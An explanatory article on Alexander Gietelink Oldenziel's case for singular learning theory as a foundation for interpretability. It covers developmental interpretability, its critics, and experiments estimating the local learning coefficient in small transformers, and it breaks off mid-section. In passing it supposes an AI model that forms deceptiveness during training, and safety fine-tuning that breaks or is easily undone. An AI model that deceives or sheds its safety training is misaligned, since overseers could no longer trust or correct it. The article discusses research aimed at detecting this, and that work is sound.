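# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on mechanistic interpretability and its need for theoretical foundations

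## What does Gietelink Oldenziel say mechanistic interpretability lacks?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained neural network. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher with a background in mathematics, thinks this work needs a mathematical theory of how networks learn. He has promoted two candidates, singular learning theory (SLT) and computational mechanics. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and others developed, is about the minimal structure that a predictor of a process must have.

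### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a simple transformation of the sum to the next layer. The units' values for a given input are the network's activations. Training sets the weights automatically. The network processes an example, a formula measures how far its output is from the desired one, and an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, called the loss. A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that came next. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss as a height above a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves roughly downhill on it.

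After training, the developers have a function that works and a very long list of numbers from which they can learn almost nothing about why it works. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for parts they can name. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a group of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation. One much-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some components detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name, Mary.

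Chris Olah and colleagues proposed features and circuits as the basic units of the field. According to the encyclopedia article *Mechanistic interpretability*, in 2021 Olah's team at the AI company Anthropic then reverse-engineered toy transformers (the network design behind today's language models) with one and two attention layers. They recovered the whole algorithm by which such a model continues a sequence it has seen before. The field's goal extends well beyond toy models, and the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines it as a complete specification of a network's computation.

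### How he came to the subject

Gietelink Oldenziel has mostly been a persuader and organiser in this story. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, described his role to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Murfet had been working through Watanabe's book with a few students when Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask how the theory could apply to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Murfet did not answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet told him he did not think SLT was useful for alignment.

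Murfet changed his mind after reading more of the alignment literature. He already believed that controlling advanced AI was a serious problem, and he had come to believe that AI was going to work, but he had not connected the two beliefs. He credits Gietelink Oldenziel with making him do so. By mid-2023 Murfet had sketched how SLT might help explain the growth of structure in networks, by analogy with developmental biology. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students turned the sketch into developmental interpretability, a research programme on how structure forms in a network during training.

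The first public event was a two-week workshop in June and July 2023, held online and then in Berkeley, with Gietelink Oldenziel among the speakers. The announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023), advertised lectures on thermodynamics, catastrophe theory and algebraic geometry, and a weekend of building tools. That October, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel launched a research organisation with a $142,000 grant in *Announcing Timaeus* (2023). Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student at University College London, was responsible for strategy and outreach. The founders credited the research agenda to Murfet.

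He then turned to conferences covering a wider range of mathematics. In *Announcing ILIAD*, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) invited over a hundred people to look for the "True Names" of alignment, alignment researchers' term for exact definitions of ideas that so far exist only informally. Murfet and Crutchfield were on the list of speakers. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) presented the second meeting, held in August 2025, as an effort to build "scientific foundations for AI alignment". *Announcing: ILIADIII* (2026) set the third for August 2026. In *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) published exercises and lecture notes from a month-long course for students of mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science, with SLT among the topics.

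Gietelink Oldenziel directs readers of his profile page to two running threads of short notes for most of his writing. The longer texts on interpretability have several authors, which limits what one can attribute to him alone.

### The argument, step by step

The fullest version of the argument is *You Are What You Eat*, a February 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and six others, including Gietelink Oldenziel (fifth author) and Murfet (last). Together, the paper and the earlier posts contain five premises. All are shared positions, except for one comment under the fourth that is Gietelink Oldenziel's own.

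1. Good performance leaves open how a network computes its answers. Many weight settings fit the training data equally well, and some of them solve the problem in different ways, so two networks with the same loss can behave differently on new inputs. For Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (February 2025) this makes standard testing insufficient as an assurance of safety.

2. Features and circuits describe the computation, but nobody has a mathematical account of how they determine behaviour on new inputs. The same eight authors praise the field's discoveries, among them activation patterns for individual people, emotions and programming concepts. They then write that the connection between such structure and generalisation "remains to be mathematically clarified".

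3. Structure enters a network through training, so a theory of learning is the natural place to look for that account. The founders of Timaeus made this bet in October 2023, when they proposed to study circuits by finding the abrupt changes in training at which they form. The 2025 paper spells out the chain. Patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training leaves structure in the model.

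4. SLT is a promising theory of this kind. The workshop announcement of April 2023 called it a path towards "novel, scalable interpretability tools", and the Timaeus founders expected it to improve understanding of the structures that large networks learn. In an undated comment of his own, Gietelink Oldenziel is blunter. Classical learning theory is "flawed", he writes, because it predicts that networks should overfit (fit their training examples at the expense of new ones) when in fact they do not, and the correct way to understand this is through SLT.

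5. Present-day safety training depends on the same poorly understood chain. Developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples, or reward answers that human raters prefer, and leave the training algorithm to turn this into internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (February 2025) conclude that developers have no current basis for confidence that they can align advanced systems.

Murfet used arithmetic to explain the danger to Filan. Rules of arithmetic account for a huge number of observations, so a network may store them deeply. Preferences that developers add late in training account for far fewer, and may sit closer to the surface. When the world changes, the shallow structure could break while the deep structure keeps working, leaving a capable system without its safety training. Murfet thought this view of the problem was sensible and well grounded, but he called his account of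 how SLT might help a motivating story without a lot of support so far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add two pieces of evidence for the danger. They point to other researchers' finding that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, and to a result from SLT that a Bayesian learner with limited data can prefer a simple, wrong solution to a complex, right one, even when the data single out the right one. They acknowledge that the second result concerns Bayesian inference, while real networks learn by SGD.

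The third premise looks weakest to me. Circuits do form during training, but researchers can watch them form without any theory by examining copies of a network saved at different points. Anthropic's researchers studied the circuits for repeated sequences in roughly this way in 2022. A theory would add a reason to expect the same thing in a network nobody has yet examined, and that is most of its value for safety. Whether SLT can supply that reason has to be tested empirically.

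### Helpful or indispensable?

The texts support the claim that interpretability would benefit from a theory of learning, but not the stronger claim that it cannot succeed without one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues title a section "Understanding is Necessary", but they mean that alignment requires understanding the whole route from data to behaviour. On interpretability, they say researchers "should work towards" mathematical foundations, in Bayesian statistics and in "other mathematical, statistical and physical frameworks". They also credit sparse autoencoders, a fairly simple technique for splitting activations into features, with showing that interpretability is possible to some degree. This technique owes nothing to SLT, so it would be odd for them to praise it if they thought the field could not progress without SLT.

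The Timaeus posts are conditional too. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders called developmental interpretability a good investment "in a world where" many important structures form in abrupt transitions, and they made it a priority to find out whether we live in that world. Four months later, in *Timaeus's First Four Months* (2024), they listed the usefulness of SLT for deep learning among the main uncertainties they had started with. In his own comments, Gietelink Oldenziel also describes a planned series of posts with a co-author named Adam as "somewhat of an ode to information theory as a tool for interpretability", which suggests that he wants more mathematics in the field and is not particular about which kind.

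The weaker claim also has support well outside his circle. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many universities, judge that the field's methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement before the field can deliver many of the hoped-for benefits. Hoogland and Murfet are co-authors, so the paper is not wholly independent of the SLT group, but most of the others are known for experimental work.

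Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues anticipate the objection that trial and error is enough. They answer that engineers built steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures began to kill people, and that nuclear reactors needed theory from the start. The analogy is fair up to a point, but it also shows that the steam industry ran for a long time on very little theory, and that the accidents came first. An empiricist could accept all this and still ask why the theory should be ready before the experiments that would guide it. Their implicit answer is that with very powerful AI, nobody may get the chance to learn from the accidents.

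### A defence of research that outsiders cannot judge

In a short forum note about science as a whole, Gietelink Oldenziel offers a general reason to fund a theory now even if its benefits for safety are years away. Funders usually require research to be legible, meaning that outsiders can see why it is worth doing. He thinks this requirement does damage because it ties a project to what its least informed stakeholder understands and pushes research towards the simple and short-sighted. He argues that new research is illegible by nature, since someone would already have done it if its value were obvious. He suspects that giving money to smart people, or awarding grants by lottery, would work better.

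A commenter named Thomas wanted data, because accidental discoveries make better stories and people remember too many of them. He suggested going through the list of Nobel laureates and asking whether their work had looked promising beforehand. Gietelink Oldenziel warned that hindsight would contaminate such a test, and thought the burden of proof lay with those who believe science is legible. He also narrowed his claim, agreeing that most progress comes from conventional academic routes and that one can predict it broadly from talent, institutions and fields with good feedback. But he maintained that outsiders cannot judge a particular direction, because that takes specialised knowledge.

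Thomas then distinguished legibility to lay people from legibility to other experts. He argued that experts in a field can usually follow the reasoning behind a new approach, and that the person pursuing it knows little more than they do about whether it will succeed. Gietelink Oldenziel welcomed the distinction and broadly agreed, but added that very successful researchers can often explain in detail why the rival approaches will fail. Another commenter offered a counterexample to the original claim, saying that the airborne spread of viruses such as the common cold was neglected for a long time even though it was never hard to understand.

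I think Thomas had the stronger argument in this exchange. Once experts can judge a direction, the note is no longer a defence against experts who doubt a research programme, and outsiders find bad theory just as hard to assess as good theory. The note is still a decent argument against demanding a product from SLT research within a year, but it gives no reason to prefer SLT to any other difficult mathematics. To find such a reason, one has to ask people who know deep learning theory.

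### The poor record of theory

One of them is the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, who published several sceptical posts in April 2026. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan (2026) assessed a manifesto for "learning mechanics", a proposed physics-style theory of the training process. He reported that nearly everyone is pessimistic about theory, including the people who build AI systems and most academics, and that all but three or four groups of independent safety researchers gave up on it long ago. The main practical success he could find was a set of rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate as a network grows, and engineers can find those rules by experiment or with a toy model. Learning mechanics is also not meant to recover the algorithm inside any particular network, which is the goal of interpretability.

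In the discussion below that post, a commenter argued that the failure of sophisticated theories of learning suggests that the missing explanation lies in the data. *You Are What You Eat* takes a similar position. Chan replied with his most damaging comparison, between deep learning theory and toy models of superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has directions to hold them. The toy models need little mathematics, but they led to sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool of interpretability. Chan thinks this arguably makes them more productive than all of deep learning theory, and notes that at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. He also asked the commenter why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists at all.

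*The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) revisits a 2016 experiment showing that ordinary networks can memorise random labels, a result that Chan, who wrote the piece, thinks ended the classical approach. Dmitry Vaintrob, who researches such theories, objected in the comments that Chan was conflating different kinds of theory. He imagined people with roughly the physics of the years before the Second World War who feared that the sun would destroy the earth. They would have rough heuristics, an exact theory of the hydrogen atom, some limiting cases that hold only approximately, a few puzzling observations and crude instruments, but none of these would explain the sun. Vaintrob argued that physicists came to explain the sun by improving all of these together, and that a theory accounts for only a tiny part of what people observe until it reaches a critical mass. He thinks interpretability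 is at the same stage as that early physics, with sparse autoencoders as one of its instruments and small arithmetic tasks as its equivalent of the hydrogen atom.

Chan replied that by the mid-1930s astronomers knew what the sun was made of. They knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington had argued in the 1920s that this difference powers the sun. They had also related the mass of stars to their brightness and proposed white dwarfs and neutron stars as possible end states. Deep learning theory has no comparable knowledge of the two central points, composition and source of energy, which Chan likens to the mechanism by which training produces capable systems. Chan preferred the precedent of Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was about 20 million years old. That was far too young, and no further work in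 classical mechanics could have corrected him, because the missing ideas were radioactivity and relativity.

Vaintrob conceded that his history had been a cartoon. I think his general point still holds, since a theory can be on the right track long before it explains the thing people care about. But a theory on the wrong track can look exactly the same, as Kelvin's did. To tell them apart, Chan asks that a theory which aims to explain large parts of deep learning either offer a clear insight that learning theory lacked before 2019 or be supported by interesting experimental results. He wants much more theory research, and he thinks SLT meets the first condition, because the older theory used the wrong notion of generalisation and overlooked degeneracy, the freedom to change weights in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. He granted the same for computational mechanics. He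 also admitted that he had not kept up with SLT, so he is judging its ideas rather than its results. Someone replying in the thread disputes even that credit, arguing that the insights are older than SLT and mostly have nothing to do with singularities.

Chan softened his view within days. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), he described rereading the work on mean field theory, which studies extremely wide networks by tracking the average behaviour of their units. He had credited the rules for scaling up a network to one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang. He now saw that Yang had built on an earlier line of research, which had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. This work still did not explain why SGD finds solutions that generalise, or which features a network will learn. When a reader remarked that the scaling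 rules seemed irrelevant to safety, Chan agreed.

His change of mind supports the general case for theory more than it supports Gietelink Oldenziel's choice of theories. When a commenter asked whether SLT had already explained why networks generalise, even a defender of SLT in the thread said it had not. The defender said SLT shows that very large models need not generalise badly, but not why trained ones generalise well.

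Gietelink Oldenziel accepts in part another objection, that good theory might make AI more powerful before it makes it safer. In an undated comment he agreed that theoretical insight into agency and intelligence has a real chance of leading to gains in capability, and the Timaeus founders conceded a similar risk for SLT. Such gains would also leave less time for the theory to mature. In a bet on timing, he paid the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo $1,000 and is due $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if artificial general intelligence has not arrived by mid-2030.

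## What is singular learning theory, and how did developmental interpretability build on it?

Gietelink Oldenziel complains that classical learning theory wrongly predicts overfitting. This puzzle became hard to ignore in 2016, after the random-label experiment that Chan thinks ended the classical approach.

### Networks that can memorise anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly relabeled CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A horse might now be labeled a truck, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights scored 100% on the training photographs and 9.78% on new ones, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also scored 100% in training, but it got 86% to 89% of new photographs right,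 depending on which standard methods for reducing overfitting the researchers used. They didn't adjust the training procedure for the random labels, and the network took only a little longer to fit them. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

Classical theory guarantees good performance on new data when the class of models is inflexible enough. One measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well they can fit random labels, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues had just tested. Large networks are so flexible on both measures that the guarantee no longer rules out poor performance on new data. The network that generalised and the one that memorised also had the same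 architecture and training algorithm, so no measure that ignores the labels can distinguish them.

Gietelink Oldenziel's wording is a little too strong for this part of the theory, because an empty guarantee does not predict failure. It fits the classical account of Bayesian learning better, in which a model with d weights and n training examples has an expected error on new data of about d/2n, beyond the error that no model could avoid. Hoogland presents the puzzle this way in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. For the Inception network, the formula gives an error of about 16, on a scale where guessing evenly among the ten classes gives 2.3. Applying the formula here is a caricature, since it is reliable only when examples far outnumber weights, but it is the formula that SLT corrects.

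### Measuring how much the weights can move

The correction starts from the fact that many weight settings give the same function. A common type of unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's output the same. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value. Murfet told Filan that the freedom to double and halve exists throughout a network and is rather boring. He finds SLT interesting because solutions differ in how much freedom they leave the weights, and these differences reflect how the solutions model the data.

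Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different functions. Other models, including neural networks, are singular. The learning coefficient λ measures how degenerate a solution is. As a small tolerance ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Near one particular weight setting, λ is called the local learning coefficient (LLC), which researchers estimate by sampling.

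For example, in a model with one weight w, a loss of w² stays within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A lower λ means a wider interval when ε is small, and the ratio between the lengths grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.0001, the interval for w⁴ is ten times as long as the one for w² (0.2 versus 0.02). When ε is ten thousand times smaller, it is a hundred times as long (0.02 versus 0.0002).

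For losses that are sums of such terms, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) show how to calculate λ by adding up the contribution of each direction in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. A direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if it is free, meaning that the loss doesn't change. A regular model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2, while a model with ten weights has λ = 4 if two are free and the loss is quadratic in the other eight. A free direction can also combine several weights. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change it, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1.

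The lines of equally good weights can also cross. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) uses the loss a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. From the crossing point, changing either weight alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Geometers call such a crossing a singularity. λ is again 1/2, but the volume has an extra logarithmic factor.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when one halves an already small error. λ is therefore a measure of complexity that, unlike the number of weights, depends on the data. The same Inception network could have a low λ on the true labels and a high one on the random labels, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to the classical measures does not apply to λ.

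### A worked phase transition

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and, as examples arrive, shifts probability towards the settings that predicted them well. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. In a regular model, the posterior gathers into an ever narrower bell curve around the best setting, while in a singular model it can jump from one region of weights to another.

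How much of the posterior a region holds depends on how well its best setting fits the data and on how much room there is around that setting. After n examples with an average loss of L, the best setting has given the data a probability of e^(−nL). Settings whose loss is worse by much more than 1/n have given the data a far lower probability and hardly count. The volume of the others is about (1/n)^λ. Multiply the two quantities, take the logarithm and reverse the sign, and the result is the region's free energy:

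F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while region B has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 20. B fits the data better, but its weights have much less room. With natural logarithms, the free energies are:

| Examples (n) | Region A | Region B | Where the posterior is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 13.8 = 113.8 | 80 + 138.2 = 218.2 | A |
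| 8,100 | 810 + 18.0 = 828.0 | 648 + 180.0 = 828.0 | evenly split |
| 20,000 | 2,000 + 19.8 = 2,019.8 | 1,600 + 198.1 = 1,798.1 | B |

The penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm, so B eventually becomes more probable than A. The change is abrupt. At 7,600 examples A is still roughly 7,000 times as probable as B, and by 8,600 the odds have reversed. This is a phase transition in SLT's sense. It requires a trade-off between loss and complexity, because if B had both the lower loss and the lower λ, A would never have been the more probable of the two.

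The same numbers illustrate the warning by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that a Bayesian learner can prefer a simple, wrong solution. At 5,000 examples, the data are e^100 times more probable under B than under A, yet A holds nearly all of the posterior. If A were a shortcut and B the behaviour the developers wanted, the learner would still be using the shortcut. As Levine points out, the theory doesn't guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one.

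The formula omits smaller terms and becomes exact only as n goes to infinity. Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the errors may be very large for networks with very many weights and finite data.

### How much of the puzzle this solves

Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n, rather than the classical d/2n. Since λ can be far smaller than d/2, a model with an enormous number of weights can generalise well if its solution is degenerate enough.

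Joar Skalse, who had attended the 2023 workshop, thinks this does not explain why networks generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he constructs a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials and meets SLT's assumptions. He arranges the weights so that a complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simple one, so the learner favours the complicated polynomial and generalises badly from little data. Skalse thinks the explanation must lie in how an architecture maps weights to functions. He believes that in neural networks far more weight settings give simple functions than complicated ones, which SLT does not address.

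Murfet accepted most of this. He made the same distinction as the defender of SLT in the discussion of Chan's posts, that the theory comes close to explaining how such large models can generalise, but not why neural networks do. SLT reduces the harder question to why networks trained on natural data have a low λ, but he did not know the answer. He also conceded that people at the Berkeley workshop and elsewhere had come to believe that SLT explained more than it has. Gietelink Oldenziel's remark that SLT is the correct way to understand the failure of the classical theory is therefore fair if it refers to how large models can generalise, but too strong if it refers to why trained networks do. Murfet thought the theory's value lay, for the time being, in understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in them.

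### The 2023 programme

That was already the idea behind developmental interpretability. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, set out the programme in July 2023 to mark the end of the first workshop.

They observe that mechanistic interpretability usually studies a network after training. They propose to organise the work around phase transitions, as SLT defines them, and to find out what each one adds to the network. The name refers to developmental biology, which explains an adult organism through the key steps in its growth from an embryo. A footnote acknowledges that Naomi Saphra had already urged people to study networks throughout training. When a commenter raised this, Hoogland replied that the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them, so the programme's claim to be new depends largely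 on the theory.

The authors give three reasons for choosing phase transitions:

1. They exist. Other researchers had reported abrupt changes during training in small language models, in toy models of superposition and in the chess knowledge of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system.

2. They are easy to find. In physics, certain measurable quantities shoot up at a phase transition and large-scale order appears. SLT supplies a few quantities to watch, above all the learning coefficient, though the authors did not yet know how to devise finer ones.

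3. They may be universal. Every mouse is different, but the organs fit together in the same way, and biology depends on that. Interpretability likewise needs different networks to develop similar structures, and physicists already sort phase transitions into classes whose members behave alike.

Only the first is an observation about networks, and even that depends on a conjecture. SLT describes transitions in a posterior over weights as data accumulate, while ordinary training moves a single weight setting by gradient descent. The authors conjecture that most of the abrupt changes seen in training are transitions in SLT's sense, because the same loss landscape shapes both. Like the Timaeus announcement that followed, the post describes a bet only that enough of a network's structure forms this way. It also lists four ways the programme could fail, including transitions being too rare to matter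 or too frequent to sort through.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that this undersold the case. Between phase transitions, he argued, a network changes slowly enough that observers can see where its behaviour is heading. At a transition it changes suddenly and extrapolation fails, so these moments matter most for safety. Wentworth called his version hand-wavy, but it relies on a weaker assumption than the original argument, because transitions would still be worth watching for even if a network acquired nine tenths of its structure gradually.

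His argument assumes that somebody is measuring the right thing, since people who never test for deception would not notice a slow drift towards it. It also assumes that the warning comes in time. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could detect a transition before it happened. Murfet answered that performance on training and test data lags behind a transition. In the group's limited experience, they could detect a transition under way sooner by using λ, but he did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

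Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, had the opposite reservation. In a later review, Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but wanted it to centre on generalisation, whether or not phase transitions were involved, because alignment methods have to generalise correctly. After the exchange with Skalse, understanding generalisation looks like the more important goal and the one SLT is further from reaching.

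### Is it an alternative to the study of circuits?

Hoogland and colleagues propose a modest and an ambitious use of developmental interpretability for alignment. The modest aim is to detect when a network's structure changes during training, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and relate it to what the network can already compute. This would help people who run evaluations or study circuits know "when and where to look", so safety work would take fewer resources. The ambitious aim is for developers to step in to prevent a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness from forming, or to stop the training run.

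The ambitious aim is to read a network's history of phase transitions as a record of how its underlying program was built, with each transition as one step. This draws on the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic, under which a program in a simple formal language is the same thing as a record of its own construction from basic pieces by fixed rules, just as a proof records the steps from axioms to a theorem. The network's history would give the form of its program, and less universal, more perceptual knowledge would supply the content. This is the most speculative part of the post. Nobody has a list of the transitions a network can undergo that would match the rules a logician knows in advance, and the preliminary work the post cites concerns a different class of models.

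The researchers planned to spend six months on sanity checks, collecting examples of phase transitions in training and analysing each with existing tools. They would finish their work on toy models of superposition, then study induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences, and then networks for vision, code and other tasks whose circuits were already known. For these networks, they would save a copy at each transition, sort its weights by their role, apply mechanistic interpretability to the copy, and compare the results with the circuits in the finished network. By the end of the six months, they expected to know whether the programme "has legs". They would then add new measurements to give more detail about the structure formed in each transition.

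Developmental interpretability is hard to call an alternative to circuit analysis, since it uses circuit analysis as its instrument and known circuits as its test. Its two main motivating examples, the 2022 papers on induction heads and on superposition, also came from that field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the manifesto for learning mechanics that Chan reviewed, traces the programme to the mechanistic interpretability community and describes its goal as "a rigorous foundation for interpretability". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with Hoogland and Murfet, both present it as a complement to the analysis of trained models.

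Ji and colleagues explain why circuit analysis and SLT could not easily replace each other. Researchers assemble circuits by hand, for one task and one saved copy of the network at a time. A computer can repeat SLT's measurements over every component and every copy, but researchers cannot tell from the measurements alone which computation has changed. They can therefore use SLT to decide where to look and circuit analysis to identify what changed there.

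Developmental interpretability could be called an alternative to the study of circuits only in the ambitious half of the 2023 post, which leaves open whether the structure that forms in phase transitions consists of circuits "or something else entirely". If it turned out to be something else, researchers would need new units for describing a network, and the two approaches would become rivals.

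## Do training experiments support developmental interpretability?

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer exactly, so researchers first needed a way to estimate it. Murfet and his colleagues have since applied such estimates, and measurements derived from them, to networks with between 50,000 and nine billion weights. Gietelink Oldenziel did not co-write the main experimental papers that test the 2023 programme.

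### How to estimate the LLC

Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights and let a sampling algorithm wander around them. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss for a small batch of examples, pulls them back towards their trained values, and adds random noise. The researchers average the loss over the weights the algorithm visits, subtract the loss at the trained weights, and scale the result:

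estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of examples, and β sets how strongly the loss influences the algorithm's steps relative to the noise. When many changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the algorithm rarely reaches high loss, so the estimate is low.

The one-weight examples, w² and w⁴, show why the scaling works. If nβ is 30, as in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), and the pull is too weak to matter, the average loss is 1/60 for w² and 1/120 for w⁴. Multiplying these by 30 gives the correct values of λ, 1/2 and 1/4.

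Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true λ is known from theory, and found it accurate. In an image classifier, a higher learning rate or smaller batches lowered the LLC and raised accuracy on new images. This fits SLT's account of generalisation, although learning rate and batch size could affect the LLC and accuracy separately.

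The true λ of a transformer is unknown, and estimates of it can be wrong. The estimate assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. Partway through training they usually are not, so the algorithm can drift to a lower loss and make the estimate too small. The pull is also hard to set in large models. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the pull. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) do not claim that the exact values for their much smaller transformer are accurate, but they have reason to believe that the estimates rank its parts correctly.

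### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two networks. One was a language model with about three million weights, which learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. It had two layers of eight attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, the researchers drew a boundary between stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure within each stage:

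| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, completing the circuit that continues repeated sequences |
| 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

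The other network had about 50,000 weights. Each input was a series of number pairs produced by a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the network had to work out the rule and predict the next answer. It also went through five stages. It first learned to make the best guess it could without using the examples, and then, between steps 1,000 and 40,000, learned to use them. Over the next two stages it became worse at handling unusually large inputs, while many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero. The researchers again found nothing in the fifth stage.

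Four of the five stages in each network therefore coincide with a recognisable change, and training from other random starting points gave similar stages. But the researchers looked for these changes after drawing the boundaries, and something is nearly always changing in these networks, so some matches were likely anyway. The language model's second stage also lasted 5,600 steps, which is too long to call sudden. The experiments don't establish that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure either, so the title of the 2025 journal version, which replaces "Drives" with "and", fits the evidence better.

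The LLC also fell in some stages, including the one when the language model's previous-token heads began to form. In the usual SLT transition, the posterior moves to a more complex solution with a lower loss, so the LLC rises. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

### One attention head at a time

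An LLC for a whole network does not show where a change happens. Studying the same language model, Wang and colleagues sampled the weights of one head at a time while holding all the others fixed. They also measured the loss on different kinds of text to find out which data each head had adapted to. They call the results refined LLCs.

The researchers first sorted the heads by behaviour. Some attend to the previous token, some to the current one, and some are induction heads. The rest are multigram heads, which help to predict common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. A clustering algorithm that compared only the heads' LLC curves over training recovered the same types. The researchers could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final LLC values, which is a reason to study development.

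The refined LLCs also led to new predictions. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. The researchers inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they switched off each head in turn, this one mattered more for repeated sequences containing punctuation and special characters.

Their most interesting result is a previously unidentified circuit. To measure how much information each head held about simple multigrams, they used text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only the simple ones. From about the third stage onwards, the LLC on this text fell relative to the LLC on ordinary text. The first layer's multigram heads had some of the largest falls, which was odd because they worked mainly on multigrams throughout training. The researchers suspected that these heads were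 losing simple multigrams and starting to help second-layer heads with complicated ones.

The researchers ran a test on brackets, which one second-layer head specialises in closing. Closing nested brackets may require help from the first layer. When the researchers replaced the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to this head with an average signal, the loss on nested brackets rose, and the effect appeared at the point in training they had predicted. For non-nested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly heads use each other's output also rose between the two groups of multigram heads during the fourth stage.

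This work put the 2023 post's modest aim into practice. The LLC gave researchers a lead, which they confirmed with ordinary circuit analysis. But the model had only 16 heads, so a patient researcher could have examined every pair without a lead. The method's value depends on whether it works in models too large to examine this way.

### From watching training to steering it

By 2026, much of the group's work used a related measurement called susceptibility. It describes how part of a network would respond if a particular token, in its context, became slightly more common in the training data. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the network, because it equals a covariance over the same kind of sampled weights:

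χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

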